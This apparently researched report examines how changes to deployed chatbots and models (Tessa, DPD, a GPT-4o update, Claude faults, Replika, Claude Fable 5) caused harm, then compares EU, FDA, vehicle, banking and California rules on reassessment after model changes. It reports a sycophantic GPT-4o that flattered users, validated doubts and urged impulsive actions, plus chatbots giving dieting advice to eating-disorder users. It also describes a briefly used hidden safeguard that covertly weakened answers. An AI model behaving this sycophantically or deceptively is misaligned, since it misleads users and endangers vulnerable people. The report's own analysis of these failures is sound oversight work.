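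Yet after the failure, Thompson told The Register that the 700-person trial had "proved the system to be helpful and safe". The trial was good evidence about the old system. The same claim would have been better supported a year earlier, although even then the trial's outcomes would not have fully supported the word "safe".

No source documents an injury from the new feature or reports how many people received such advice. Rauws said it performed really well in most cases, which may be true. But for a user with an eating disorder, a small share of harmful answers can outweigh many pleasant ones.

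### DPD's years of successful use

In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the parcel company DPD, couldn't get a useful answer from its customer service chatbot and asked it to write a poem about how useless DPD was. The chatbot wrote the poem and also swore on request. Beauchamp's screenshots had more than a million views, according to The Independent's *Delivery firm’s AI chatbot swears at customer and criticises company*.

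DPD cited the maturity of its technology after its chatbot swore at a customer. The company said it had operated an AI element in its chat "successfully for a number of years" and that an error occurred after a system update the day before, according to Silicon UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears At Customer*. DPD disabled the AI element immediately.

In its statement, DPD didn't say what the update changed. It could have introduced a new model, changed the standing instructions or removed a filter. Beauchamp wrote that DPD had "replaced" its customer service chat with an AI robot, which suggests a large change, but a customer can't see what software runs the chat. Generative chatbots came into wide use only from late 2022, so DPD probably used an older kind of AI for most of those successful years. Fortune (2024) asked DPD for comment and got no immediate response.

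The documented harms are embarrassment and at least one unanswered question about a parcel. But if an update could remove the restraint on swearing, it could presumably have removed other restraints too.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A much larger company made a similar mistake despite a much longer series of tests. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and it became *sycophantic*, telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

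OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and kept the name each time. For each update, it trained the model further with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The April update combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

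Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A company that tests its changes one at a time can miss this kind of interaction.

OpenAI then tested the combined model in several ways:

- Its automated tests, including those for behaviour, generally looked good.
- In an *A/B test*, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares the results, people seemed to like it.
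- It ran its safety checks before the A/B test, but these mostly concerned malicious users and a few high-stakes subjects. No test required for release measured sycophancy.
- Expert testers spent time talking to the model, and some of them felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

OpenAI had to choose between the good numbers and the testers' unease. It released the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

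The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI evaluates such tests partly by counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it had just trained the model to earn more thumbs-up. If people tend to reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and testing. Salako and Zhao's warning about linked tests applies here, because more clicks would have increased confidence without making the fault easier to detect.

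The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could end the episode in about five days because it still had the old version.

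OpenAI hadn't proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle changes, to describe known limitations and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

There is no count of people harmed. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it supplied. A real patient could have made the same request. ChatGPT had acquired a fault much like Tessa's, even though it was a different kind of product and its maker had tested the change far more thoroughly.

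### Claude's faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic degraded the answers of its Claude models for weeks in 2025 without changing the models themselves. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's technical account of three separate faults:

1. A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
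2. A wrong setting on some servers corrupted the choice of tokens. It affected Opus 4 and 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.
3. A hidden fault in a *compiler*, a program that translates code for a particular chip, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. It disturbed a shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens.

The first fault lasted longest. Anthropic's public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), dates it from 5 August to 4 September, with a greater effect from 29 August. The notice also credits detailed user reports with helping to find the problems. Anthropic admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

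A fault like the first one can easily escape notice. Anthropic says it affected a small percentage of requests. If this was 1% and the furniture shop's employee read 50 random conversations that month, there would be a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that none was affected. Even if the employee saw a bad one, it might look like the occasional poor answer that any model gives. The three faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different machines, so users' complaints didn't point to a single cause. Anthropic's notice on 9 September listed two faults, and the later technical account described three.

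Some users suspected that Anthropic was saving money by serving worse answers at busy times. The company denies ever reducing quality because of demand. Outsiders can't fully verify this, but its explanation includes specific dates and causes, which makes it more credible than a bare denial.

Pinning its chatbot to a snapshot would not have protected a shop, because the faults were in the systems running the snapshot. The documented harms were worse answers, odd characters and broken code. Anthropic promised to use more sensitive tests and run them in more places. In a comment quoted by InfoQ, the programmer Mike Hearn noted the apparent lack of *unit tests*, which automatically check small pieces of software, and criticised the company for relying mainly on broader evaluations.

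### When users miss the old version

People can suffer from a change even if the new version works as its maker intended. Replika is an AI companion app, and roughly half of its users treat the companion as a romantic partner. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company that makes Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Luka strengthened the app's age checks and removed erotic role play for users everywhere.

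*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that after the update, companions that had returned their users' affection bluntly changed the subject. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that users got no prior notice, and many were unsure why the change had happened or how long it would last. On Reddit, people wrote of heartbreak and crisis, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention services. On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

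De Freitas and colleagues compared posts in the Replika community before and after the update. *Alignment Is Not Enough* reports that they found the share of posts about mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. The increase was statistically significant, and its timing makes the update a very likely cause. But the figures cover only posts on one forum, so they don't show that five times as many users became ill. The moderators' warnings and discussion of other people's distress could have added to the count.

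In a separate survey of 101 Replika users, De Freitas and colleagues found that respondents felt closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend. The respondents were volunteers from Replika forums, and the researchers don't claim that they represent the general population. This closeness helps explain why an update that would only annoy a map app's users could feel like a bereavement to them.

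Replika's case also suggests that a safeguard can add risk as well as reduce it. Luka had a good reason to protect children, and leaving the app unchanged would have been dangerous in another way. But the filter also affected adults whom the Italian order hadn't mentioned, and Luka's later offer shows that it could have treated long-standing users differently from the start.

ChatGPT's users had a similar experience in August 2025, when OpenAI openly replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users called GPT-5 cold and robotic, and that OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying customers. OpenAI ended developers' access to GPT-4o in February 2026. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the protest over GPT-4o's replacement and found signs of emotional attachment in 402 (27%).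 Other posters missed a tool they had built their work around.

Posts from a protest show why people objected, but they can't show how common the objection was or prove that GPT-5 was worse. One researcher also regards users' attachment to a model as a danger in itself, because it can lead them to fight the model's withdrawal. Still, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reasonably concludes from the same protest that a technical successor isn't automatically an effective replacement, because a model's value to its users develops through long use. A long record can therefore be a reason to change a product slowly, even when it is weak evidence that the product is safe.

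### Claude Fable 5 and the model that actually answers

In 2026, Anthropic began switching models openly and deliberately. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, which it considered capable enough at computer security and biology to help attackers. Safety filters called *classifiers* check each request. If one detects a risky subject, an older, less capable model (originally Claude Opus 4.8) answers instead, and the user is supposed to see a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions and acknowledged that the filters would catch some harmless requests.

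One safeguard worked differently, according to a passage Willison (2026) quotes from the model's 319-page safety report. Fable 5 would still answer requests to help develop advanced AI models, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness without telling the user, by modifying the instructions, altering the model's internal signals or applying a small amount of extra training. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

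*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports a backlash within hours, including from people who usually agree with Anthropic about safety. Critics objected that users could receive a deliberately weakened answer and think it was the model's best. A researcher comparing Fable 5 with its predecessor on such tasks could also have mistaken the effect of the hidden safeguard for a regression.

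Anthropic reversed the policy about a day after the release. In a statement quoted by Willison, it explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it must be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. Despite this advantage, Anthropic concluded that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that a visible switch replaced the hidden safeguard on 11 June.

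Anthropic's own apps now give users fairly complete information about model switches. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that when a switch happens, a notice appears, a label names the model that answered, and the conversation stays with the older model until the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a blocked request then pauses the conversation. The classifiers that trigger switches also read files and search results, so text the user never typed can cause a switch.

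Developers get more detail but have to do more themselves. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, switching is off by default for them. If the furniture shop rented Fable 5 and a classifier blocked a question before the model began to answer, the shop's software would receive a response marked as successful but containing no text. Unless the programmers had planned for this, a customer might see an empty box.

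If the shop turns switching on, each response includes the name of the model that produced it and, normally, a marker where one model took over from another. But after a switch, Anthropic can send the rest of the conversation straight to the older model for about an hour, and those later responses have no marker. A programmer who counted markers would therefore miss some of the older model's answers, but could find them by reading the model name in every response. *Fallbacks*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explains that the institute's testing software does this automatically.

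The shop can also choose a fixed list of up to three replacement models or a "default" setting, which behaves like an alias because Anthropic picks the replacement. In Anthropic's apps, the replacement for questions about biology has already changed to Opus 5, while Opus 4.8 still takes over questions about hacking.

The safeguards have also changed often. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (Montti, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned on 1 July after a suspension, with a new classifier that may block more harmless requests. On 6 August, Anthropic updated the biology classifier on its own services, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's to follow. For a time, customers using the same model name could therefore get different filters depending on the provider.

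A new version can also be less safe in some respects, even when the company is open about the switch. In its safety report, Anthropic acknowledges that the new model responded worse than its predecessor in some ways to users discussing suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with these problems by changing the system prompt of its own app. A business that rents the model and writes its own instructions would presumably have to solve them again.

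### What changed, and who noticed

Only some of these products got a new model. The table separates the kinds of change, because they call for different precautions.

| Case | What changed | Who knew beforehand | How people noticed | How long it took | Documented harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa | A generative component joined the scripted replies | Cass; NEDA says it didn't know | A user's screenshots | At least five months after the upgrade, then under a day to shut down | Dieting advice; no count of people affected |
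| DPD | Not disclosed | DPD | A customer's screenshots | About a day | Swearing and embarrassment |
| GPT-4o update | The same model, trained further | OpenAI, which didn't proactively announce it | Users' feedback and OpenAI's monitoring | About three days to notice, five to reverse | Flattery and encouragement of harmful behaviour; no count of injuries |
| Claude in 2025 | Infrastructure | Nobody | Largely users' reports | Up to a month | Worse answers and broken code |
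| Replika | A filter on intimate conversation | Luka | Users saw it directly | Up to seven weeks until Luka offered the old version | Distress; more posts about mental health |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | A new default model | OpenAI | Users saw it directly | OpenAI temporarily restored the old model | Grief and disrupted work |
| Fable 5, visible switching | A filter that selects another model | Anthropic, which announced it | A notice in the conversation | At once | Some harmless requests blocked or sent to a weaker model |
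| Fable 5, hidden limit | Instructions, internal signals or extra training | Anthropic and readers of its safety report | Readers found the passage | About a day to reverse | None documented |

Pinning a snapshot protects a customer from changes like those to GPT-4o, but not necessarily from a filter like Replika's. Nobody outside DPD can know whether pinning would have helped there. Advance notice helps with planned changes, but not with a fault the supplier hasn't discovered.

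How long it takes to notice a fault depends partly on how odd the fault looks. A chatbot that swears is obviously broken, but one that recommends fruit and fewer calories may seem helpful to anyone without an eating disorder. The time also depends on how many people use the service. Suppose a new fault appears in one conversation in 1,000, and one in 100 of the people who encounter it reports it. On average, the first report arrives after 100,000 conversations. A service with a million conversations a day would wait about two and a half hours for it, while the furniture shop, with a million in three years, would wait nearly four months. If the shop used a name like deepseek-chat, whose versions lasted about two months on average, the supplier would probably have replaced the faulty model before anyone complained.

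## Rules that require a new assessment after a change

The furniture shop waited nearly four months for the first report of a fault. A law could shorten such a wait by requiring somebody to test the product whenever its model changes. Several laws and guidelines require a new assessment after certain changes, but most place the duty on a company that may not know its model has changed.

One case shows how they differ. Suppose a small software firm sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and the furniture shop uses it to hire warehouse staff. The tool calls a model by an alias, and the AI company that supplies the model moves the alias to a new snapshot. The software firm and the shop have changed nothing, but a different model now ranks the applicants. This is ordinary practice. Abraham and Bucknall quote Google's documentation of an alias that always points to the latest stable Gemini model,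 and they report that the host Groq automatically moves requests for older Llama models to newer ones.

### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for *high-risk* systems. These include software for hiring, education and critical infrastructure, as well as AI in some regulized products, such as medical devices. The company that sells such a system is its *provider*, and the organisation that uses it is the *deployer*. Before selling the system, the provider must carry out a *conformity assessment* to show that it meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

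The Act defines a *substantial modification* in the European Commission's *Article 3* as a change, made after the system went on sale, that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan. The change must also either affect the system's compliance or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment for a substantially modified system, even if only its current deployer keeps using it.

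None of these rules bind the software firm yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and similar systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, therefore describes the Act as applying in part.

Even after December 2027, it will be uncertain whether a model swap counts as a change that requires a new assessment. The Act's definition applies only if compliance "is affected", so someone has to show, for example, that the new model ranks applicants less accurately or less fairly. But Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, covers any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a change of software architecture as an example. Nearly every model swap would qualify under that wording. A preamble can guide a court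 but can't override the articles, and under the definition's stricter wording, a firm may need to test the new model just to find out whether a new assessment is required. The Act's separate duty to monitor a system after sale should reduce this problem, at least for firms that monitor well.

In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) considers almost the same case, a hiring tool whose vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one and significantly changes its accuracy. Schnurr leaves open whether this change requires a new assessment. The answer depends partly on whether the initial assessment anticipated such an update, so a provider can reduce its later work by describing future changes broadly at the start.

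For most high-risk systems, nobody outside the company would have to approve that description. Under Article 43, providers in seven of the eight listed areas of use, including hiring, assess their own systems without a notified body. A software firm could write that it will always use its supplier's latest model, then argue that it had planned every swap. A regulator could reply that naming a future model doesn't amount to assessing it. The Act's specific exception for planned changes is narrower. It covers systems that continue to learn after sale, which Recital 128 describes as automatically adapting how they work. A system whose supplier replaces one finished model with another doesn't fit that description well.

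If the swap counts, the provider may not have to repeat every test. Schnurr cites the EU's general guide to product rules, under which companies don't have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification didn't affect. That could save a machine builder a lot of work, but it would help the software firm much less, because the model produces every ranking.

Some consequential changes could fail to trigger a new assessment. In one of Schnurr's examples, an employer lowers the cut-off for its shortlist in a settings menu. This can change the tool's risks even though nobody has altered its code or retrained it.

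### Who is responsible for a change that nobody announced

Under the Act, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. A literal reading could make the AI company responsible for a hiring tool it has never heard of. Holding the software firm responsible seems more sensible, since it sells the tool under its own name and chose to use an alias. But the firm can't reassess a change it doesn't know about, and Schnurr finds that the Act provides little guidance on how companies should notify one another of modifications.

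The 2026 amendment helps a little. A provider and its suppliers must specify in a written agreement what information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The amended text lists AI models among the things supplied and makes breaches of this duty punishable by a fine. It does not expressly require the supplier to give notice before it moves an alias. The software firm would have to ask for that in the contract, and a small customer may have little influence over a large AI company's standard terms.

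Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation up to date and give some of it to companies that build on their models. A careful software firm could learn a lot about the new model from this documentation, but not how well it ranks warehouse workers.

*Article 96* requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. In June 2026, Schnurr described them as forthcoming and suggested that they list changes that do and do not count as substantial. A supplier's model swap would be a good candidate for one of those lists because it is common and disputed.

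### Systems already on the market

A high-risk system that went on the market before the Act's new rules apply stays outside them unless its design changes significantly after that date. According to the 2026 amendment, a provider that lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit before that date can keep selling others of the same type without further requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

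This resembles the medical device rules that reward maturity, but it requires much less. A hiring tool could qualify with a single sale on 1 December 2027 and no record of safe use.

The exemption makes sense for a factory machine, whose owner bought it under the old rules and may have no practical way to rebuild it. It works less well for software that runs on a supplier's model. The amendment refers to "individual units" of a "type and model", which suits a product manufactured in identical copies. The hiring tool may exist as one program on one server, and another company owns the part that does the ranking.

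The date matters too, because only changes after it can end the exemption. If the tool's alias switched to a new model about every two months, as deepseek-chat's did on average, a tool launched today would go through about six models before December 2027 without losing the exemption. The first swap after that date might end it, if a change of model is a significant change of design. The Act's original preamble treats "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, so it is just as unclear whether a model swap qualifies.

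### One-third of the training compute

The European Commission has published a numerical threshold for a different question, which is when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a model provider itself. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens when the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁵.

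Companies that modify a model often don't know how much compute was used to train the original. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the guidelines then use a fallback threshold, which is one-third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model carries systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ if it doesn't. Few companies that fine-tune a model will come near either threshold. The Commission intends this, because it doesn't want every small firm that adapts a model to take on a model maker's paperwork. A firm that does cross the threshold has to document only its own modification.

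The threshold would not cover the re-pointed alias because, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), it applies only to downstream companies. Changes the original maker makes to a model after its large initial training run are part of that model's life cycle and never create a new model. By that logic, GPT-4o remained the same model through all five major updates, including the sycophantic one. If the AI company instead moves the alias to a model from a new training run, that model needs its own documentation, but the guidelines still don't require anyone to retest the hiring tool.

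Computing power is an attractive proxy because it is easy to count, but it measures the effort behind a change rather than its effect. Abraham and Bucknall criticise the guideline for missing many changes outside the model. Their criticism is fair if people use the threshold to judge risk, though the Commission wrote it to decide who counts as a model's provider.

### Changes the FDA approves in advance

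In the US, the manufacturer of a medical device generally needs a new FDA clearance for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its intended use. The word "could" makes this trigger broader than the EU's definition. The manufacturer decides whether a change qualifies, and records its reasons if it concludes that no submission is needed.

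A *predetermined change control plan* lets the FDA approve a range of changes before the manufacturer makes them. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. FDA staff review it together with the device.

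Suppose a company that makes breast-screening software wants to retrain it every year. The company's plan might require it to test each new version on 10,000 stored mammograms with known outcomes. The new version would have to find at least as many cancers as the old one, with no more false alarms. If it passes, the company can release it to hospitals without another FDA submission or review. If it fails, the hospitals keep the old version.

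The plan can't cover open-ended changes, because the guidance calls for specific modifications that the manufacturer can verify and validate. A plan to use whatever model the supplier releases next would probably not qualify. A competitor that cites the device as a precedent must compare its own product with the version the FDA reviewed, not with later versions made under the plan, so the planned changes don't set the standard for other products.

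If the screening software called its model by an alias, its manufacturer would be responsible for the swap. The manufacturer would probably have broken the rules even before the swap, by failing to control a critical component. The quality standard ISO 13485, which the FDA incorporated into its own rules in February 2026, requires manufacturers to have, where applicable, a written agreement under which suppliers announce relevant changes before making them. The AI Act has no equally explicit rule for model suppliers.

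The FDA's approach has gaps. A doctor may consult a general chatbot that its maker doesn't sell for medical purposes, and the maker can replace the model without clearance. A plan also covers one device, while hospitals connect several. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set the alarm thresholds on the ward. The first system's maker retrains it under an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the scores now mean something slightly different, so the unchanged ward system may start missing patients who are getting worse.

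### A version number for cars

UN Regulation 156, which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024, comes closest to directly addressing the problem of aliases. It covers software updates to vehicles in countries that use *type approval*, where an authority approves a design before the manufacturer sells the vehicle. The US doesn't use type approval.

The regulation provides for an identifier called the RXSWIN, where X stands for the number of another UN regulation, such as the one on steering. The identifier represents all the software relevant to approval under that other regulation. If the manufacturer changes this software in a way that requires an extended or new approval, it must change the identifier, which an inspector can read through the car's diagnostic port. An alias, by contrast, stays the same when the software behind it changes.

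Before each update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects an approved system and whether other systems in the car depend on the updated one. Schnurr's imaginary hospital would benefit from that second check. The manufacturer must also keep a register of the software versions behind each identifier, with data to confirm that nobody has altered them. If an update affects an approved feature, the authority must extend the approval or grant a new one, and the manufacturer repeats whatever tests that requires.

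But the manufacturer makes the first judgement, and the authority mainly checks that it has a sound procedure for doing so. Software unrelated to an approval, such as a voice assistant that recommends restaurants, doesn't need an RXSWIN. The regulation also doesn't fit models on a supplier's server well, because it defines an update as a package that upgrades software. When a supplier points an alias to a new model, no package reaches the car. This matters little while steering and braking run on software inside the vehicle, but it would matter a great deal if a manufacturer moved such a function to a rented model.

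### Banks and generative AI

American bank supervisors have dealt with changing models for longer than most regulators. Their 2011 guidance on model risk told banks to validate a model again after a material change, to review every model at least once a year, and to apply the same principles to models bought from vendors. The yearly review was useful because it didn't depend on anyone noticing a change.

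In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies replaced that guidance. The new version excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are novel and changing quickly. It therefore gives detailed guidance on validating the bank's logistic regression scorecard, which uses a method many decades old, but doesn't cover a chatbot that explains loans to the bank's customers. If a supplier swaps the chatbot's model, the guidance doesn't call for new validation.

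This exclusion is the reverse of treating maturity as a sign of low risk. The supervisors used novelty as a reason to postpone specific guidance, in the period when banks have the least experience to rely on. There is a case for postponing it, because supervisors wrote the older principles for models that turn data into numerical estimates, and a bad rule for language models could be worse than none. Banks also still have a general duty to manage their risks, whatever technology they use.

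### California and the laboratories

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train the largest models, those using more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. If a company's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, the report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines by harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident.

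SB 53 has the advantage of putting a duty on the company that knows about the change. But each large developer sets its own criteria for when a modification is substantial, which it must describe in its published framework. The law also requires developers to inform the public rather than notify each customer, and it addresses catastrophic risks, which don't include a tool that ranks warehouse applicants unfairly. The AI company could therefore fully comply while the software firm remained unaware of the change.

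The laboratories' frameworks give some idea of what they think deserves a new test. The companies revise these documents often, so the dates matter:

- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers new frontier models, incremental updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability, and major changes in how people can use an existing model.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 calls for a further risk assessment if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.
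- Anthropic's earlier policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements. The version it adopted in February 2026 relies more on regular risk reports, which it planned to publish every three to six months.

Most of these triggers depend on a model becoming more capable, which is reasonable for the dangers the frameworks address, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. But a model can become more harmful to ordinary users without becoming more capable, as GPT-4o did when it began to flatter people. Sycophancy was not one of the categories OpenAI's framework tracked.

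Laboratories test more than their frameworks require. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine companies documented substantial re-evaluation for major releases. But the hiring tool's alias might move to a minor release, and no laboratory tests every product its customers build.

### Where the re-pointed alias leaves everyone

The table follows the same change through different products. In each row, the supplier moves the alias and the product's maker does nothing.

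| Product | Does the change trigger a rule? | Who has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool first sold in the EU after 2 December 2027 | Yes, if it affects compliance and the first assessment didn't plan for it | The software firm |
| The same tool, first sold before that date | Only if a new model is a significant change of design | The software firm |
| Breast-screening software in the US | Yes, if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness; an approved plan can replace a new submission | The device manufacturer |
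| An approved driving function | Yes, if it affects the approval, but a change on a remote server may not count as an update | The car manufacturer |
| A US bank's generative chatbot | Not under the 2026 guidance on model risk | The bank, under its general duties |
| The large model itself, under SB 53 | Yes, if it is new or the developer considers it substantially modified | The AI company, which already knows |
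| The furniture shop's own chatbot | No | Nobody |

The last row probably describes most chatbots. Customer service isn't one of the AI Act's high-risk uses, so the shop's main duty under the Act is to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine. This light treatment is defensible when the chatbot answers questions about delivery dates, but harder to defend when it explains how to fix a tall bookcase to a wall. Both uses fall in the same category because the Act assigns it by the system's intended purpose, which here is customer service.

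In most of the other rows, the product's maker has the duty to reassess after a change, but the supplier is the one who knows about the change. A maker that takes this duty seriously will therefore pin a model snapshot instead of using an alias. This may be the most useful practical effect of these rules, even though model names don't appear in most of them.

### Would broader triggers make products safer?

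Schnurr argues against requiring a new assessment after every model change, because companies constantly update AI systems and some would stop improving them if every improvement meant new paperwork. Schnurr would therefore exclude routine changes from the definition of a substantial modification. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. All three would benefit from a narrow definition, though they bear no responsibility for the paper's contents.

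The argument is strong regardless of who benefits from it. OpenAI's first remedy for GPT-4o's sycophancy, a new system prompt, was a change to a deployed product, and a rule requiring approval for it would have left people with the worse version for longer. Security fixes are even more urgent. Schnurr points to draft guidance on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which separates routine updates from substantial ones by whether they introduce new or greater risks. An update that only fixes a vulnerability would normally count as routine.

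Full approval can also take longer than the time between model updates. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary clearance within 90 days of review. If a model changed as often as deepseek-chat, the supplier would often have replaced the version under review before it was approved.

Whether a review is worth the delay depends on how often updates go wrong. Suppose an update to a medical product would prevent eight harmful errors a month. A three-month review would then allow 24 errors that the update would have prevented. Suppose also that one update in ten introduces a fault that would cause 50 errors a month for four months before anyone noticed. That is 200 errors with a probability of one in ten, or 20 on average. Even a review that caught every fault would therefore do slightly more harm than good.

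Now suppose the manufacturer spends two weeks on tests that the FDA approved in advance, and these catch three-quarters of the faults. The delay leads to four errors and the tests prevent 15 on average, so patients are better off than with either a full review or no check. Different numbers would give different results, and a product whose faults stay hidden for a year would justify a much longer review. But the example shows that the defence of narrow triggers is a much stronger argument against slow approval than against quick tests.

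Narrow triggers can also miss gradual change. If a company ignores any update that lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point, ten updates that each lower it by half a point would reduce accuracy by five points without a new assessment. Schnurr acknowledges this danger and suggests checking periodically whether small updates have added up to a substantial one, but warns that the checks would create more work. The FDA's method can prevent such drift if the plan compares every new version with the one the agency reviewed instead of with the latest release.

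The EU could copy much of this, since its definition already excludes changes planned in the first assessment, but it lacks the outside reviewer. An FDA plan is convincing partly because someone with no stake in the product has read it and can reject vague promises. A European software firm that writes and approves its own plan has much less reason to be strict.

Approval in advance also requires the maker to control when the model changes, and a pinned snapshot provides that control only until the provider retires the snapshot. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's service listed the model until 10 September. A company renting it from Amazon therefore had 143 more days to test a replacement than one renting it from Anthropic.

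## How risk tiers could follow changes in the underlying model

Where the law doesn't require a new test after a model swap, a company can write that duty into its own risk tiers. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends fixing safeguards in advance, and a review board can also decide in advance how it will respond to changes. A *re-tiering trigger* is an event or measurement after which the board must decide a system's tier again. Choosing the triggers early helps because, after a change, somebody usually has a reason to call it minor.

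### Three triggers and their duties

Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to replace vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in benchmark scores or in refusals of unsafe requests, or a new dangerous capability | Full re-evaluation |
| Behavioural drift | A measurable shift in the answers to a large fixed set of prompts | Updated documentation |
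| Component | A new system prompt, filter, retrieval system, routing rule or tool | Logged disclosure within a fixed time |

Their thresholds are only illustrative, but the triggers avoid the main weaknesses of the European Commission's computing threshold.

The proposal's duties don't always match the potential harm. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o changed the model's manner more than its abilities, so it would probably have counted as drift and required only new documentation. ServiceNow gave an old chatbot access to more powerful agents. The proposal treats new tool access as a component change, which requires only a log entry. One change can set off several triggers, so a stricter duty might have applied in either case, but the proposal doesn't guarantee it. The triggers are a good way to detect changes, but the amount of testing that follows should depend on what the product can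 do to people.

Abraham and Bucknall also propose a *safe harbour*, legal protection for people who benchmark models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. They report that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to its models in July 2025 under a clause against competing products, and that press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university. Still, researchers who depend on access to a model may avoid benchmarking it for fear of losing that access.

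### Sorting updates by their purpose

The Future Society, a nonprofit, proposes in *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* that the level of risk assessment depend on an update's purpose. Updates that expand a model's capabilities, add features or bring it to new platforms would need a comprehensive risk assessment. Minor performance improvements and updates to developer tools would get a simplified assessment or none, and regulators would encourage safety improvements. The Future Society also recommends clear thresholds, standard documentation for every change and continued monitoring.

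This would save a lot of work and avoid punishing companies for fixing things. But it relies on somebody classifying the update correctly before anyone has tested it. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be subtle. Luka added a new filter to Replika as a safety measure, and it distressed many users.

Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, tested how well an update's stated purpose predicts its effects. In their method, a developer declares before training which inputs the update should affect, and publishes a code that prevents anyone from changing the declaration later. Every changed decision on an input outside the declared set counts as *leakage*. When they trained models for a particular subject or policy with a common fine-tuning method, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions were inside the declared set.

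In one case, training a Qwen model on medicine raised its accuracy on other subjects by 1.1 percentage points, but 9.9% of its decisions on those subjects changed, and 7.7% switched between right and wrong. A company could honestly describe such a change as a medical update and still alter the model's answers about law.

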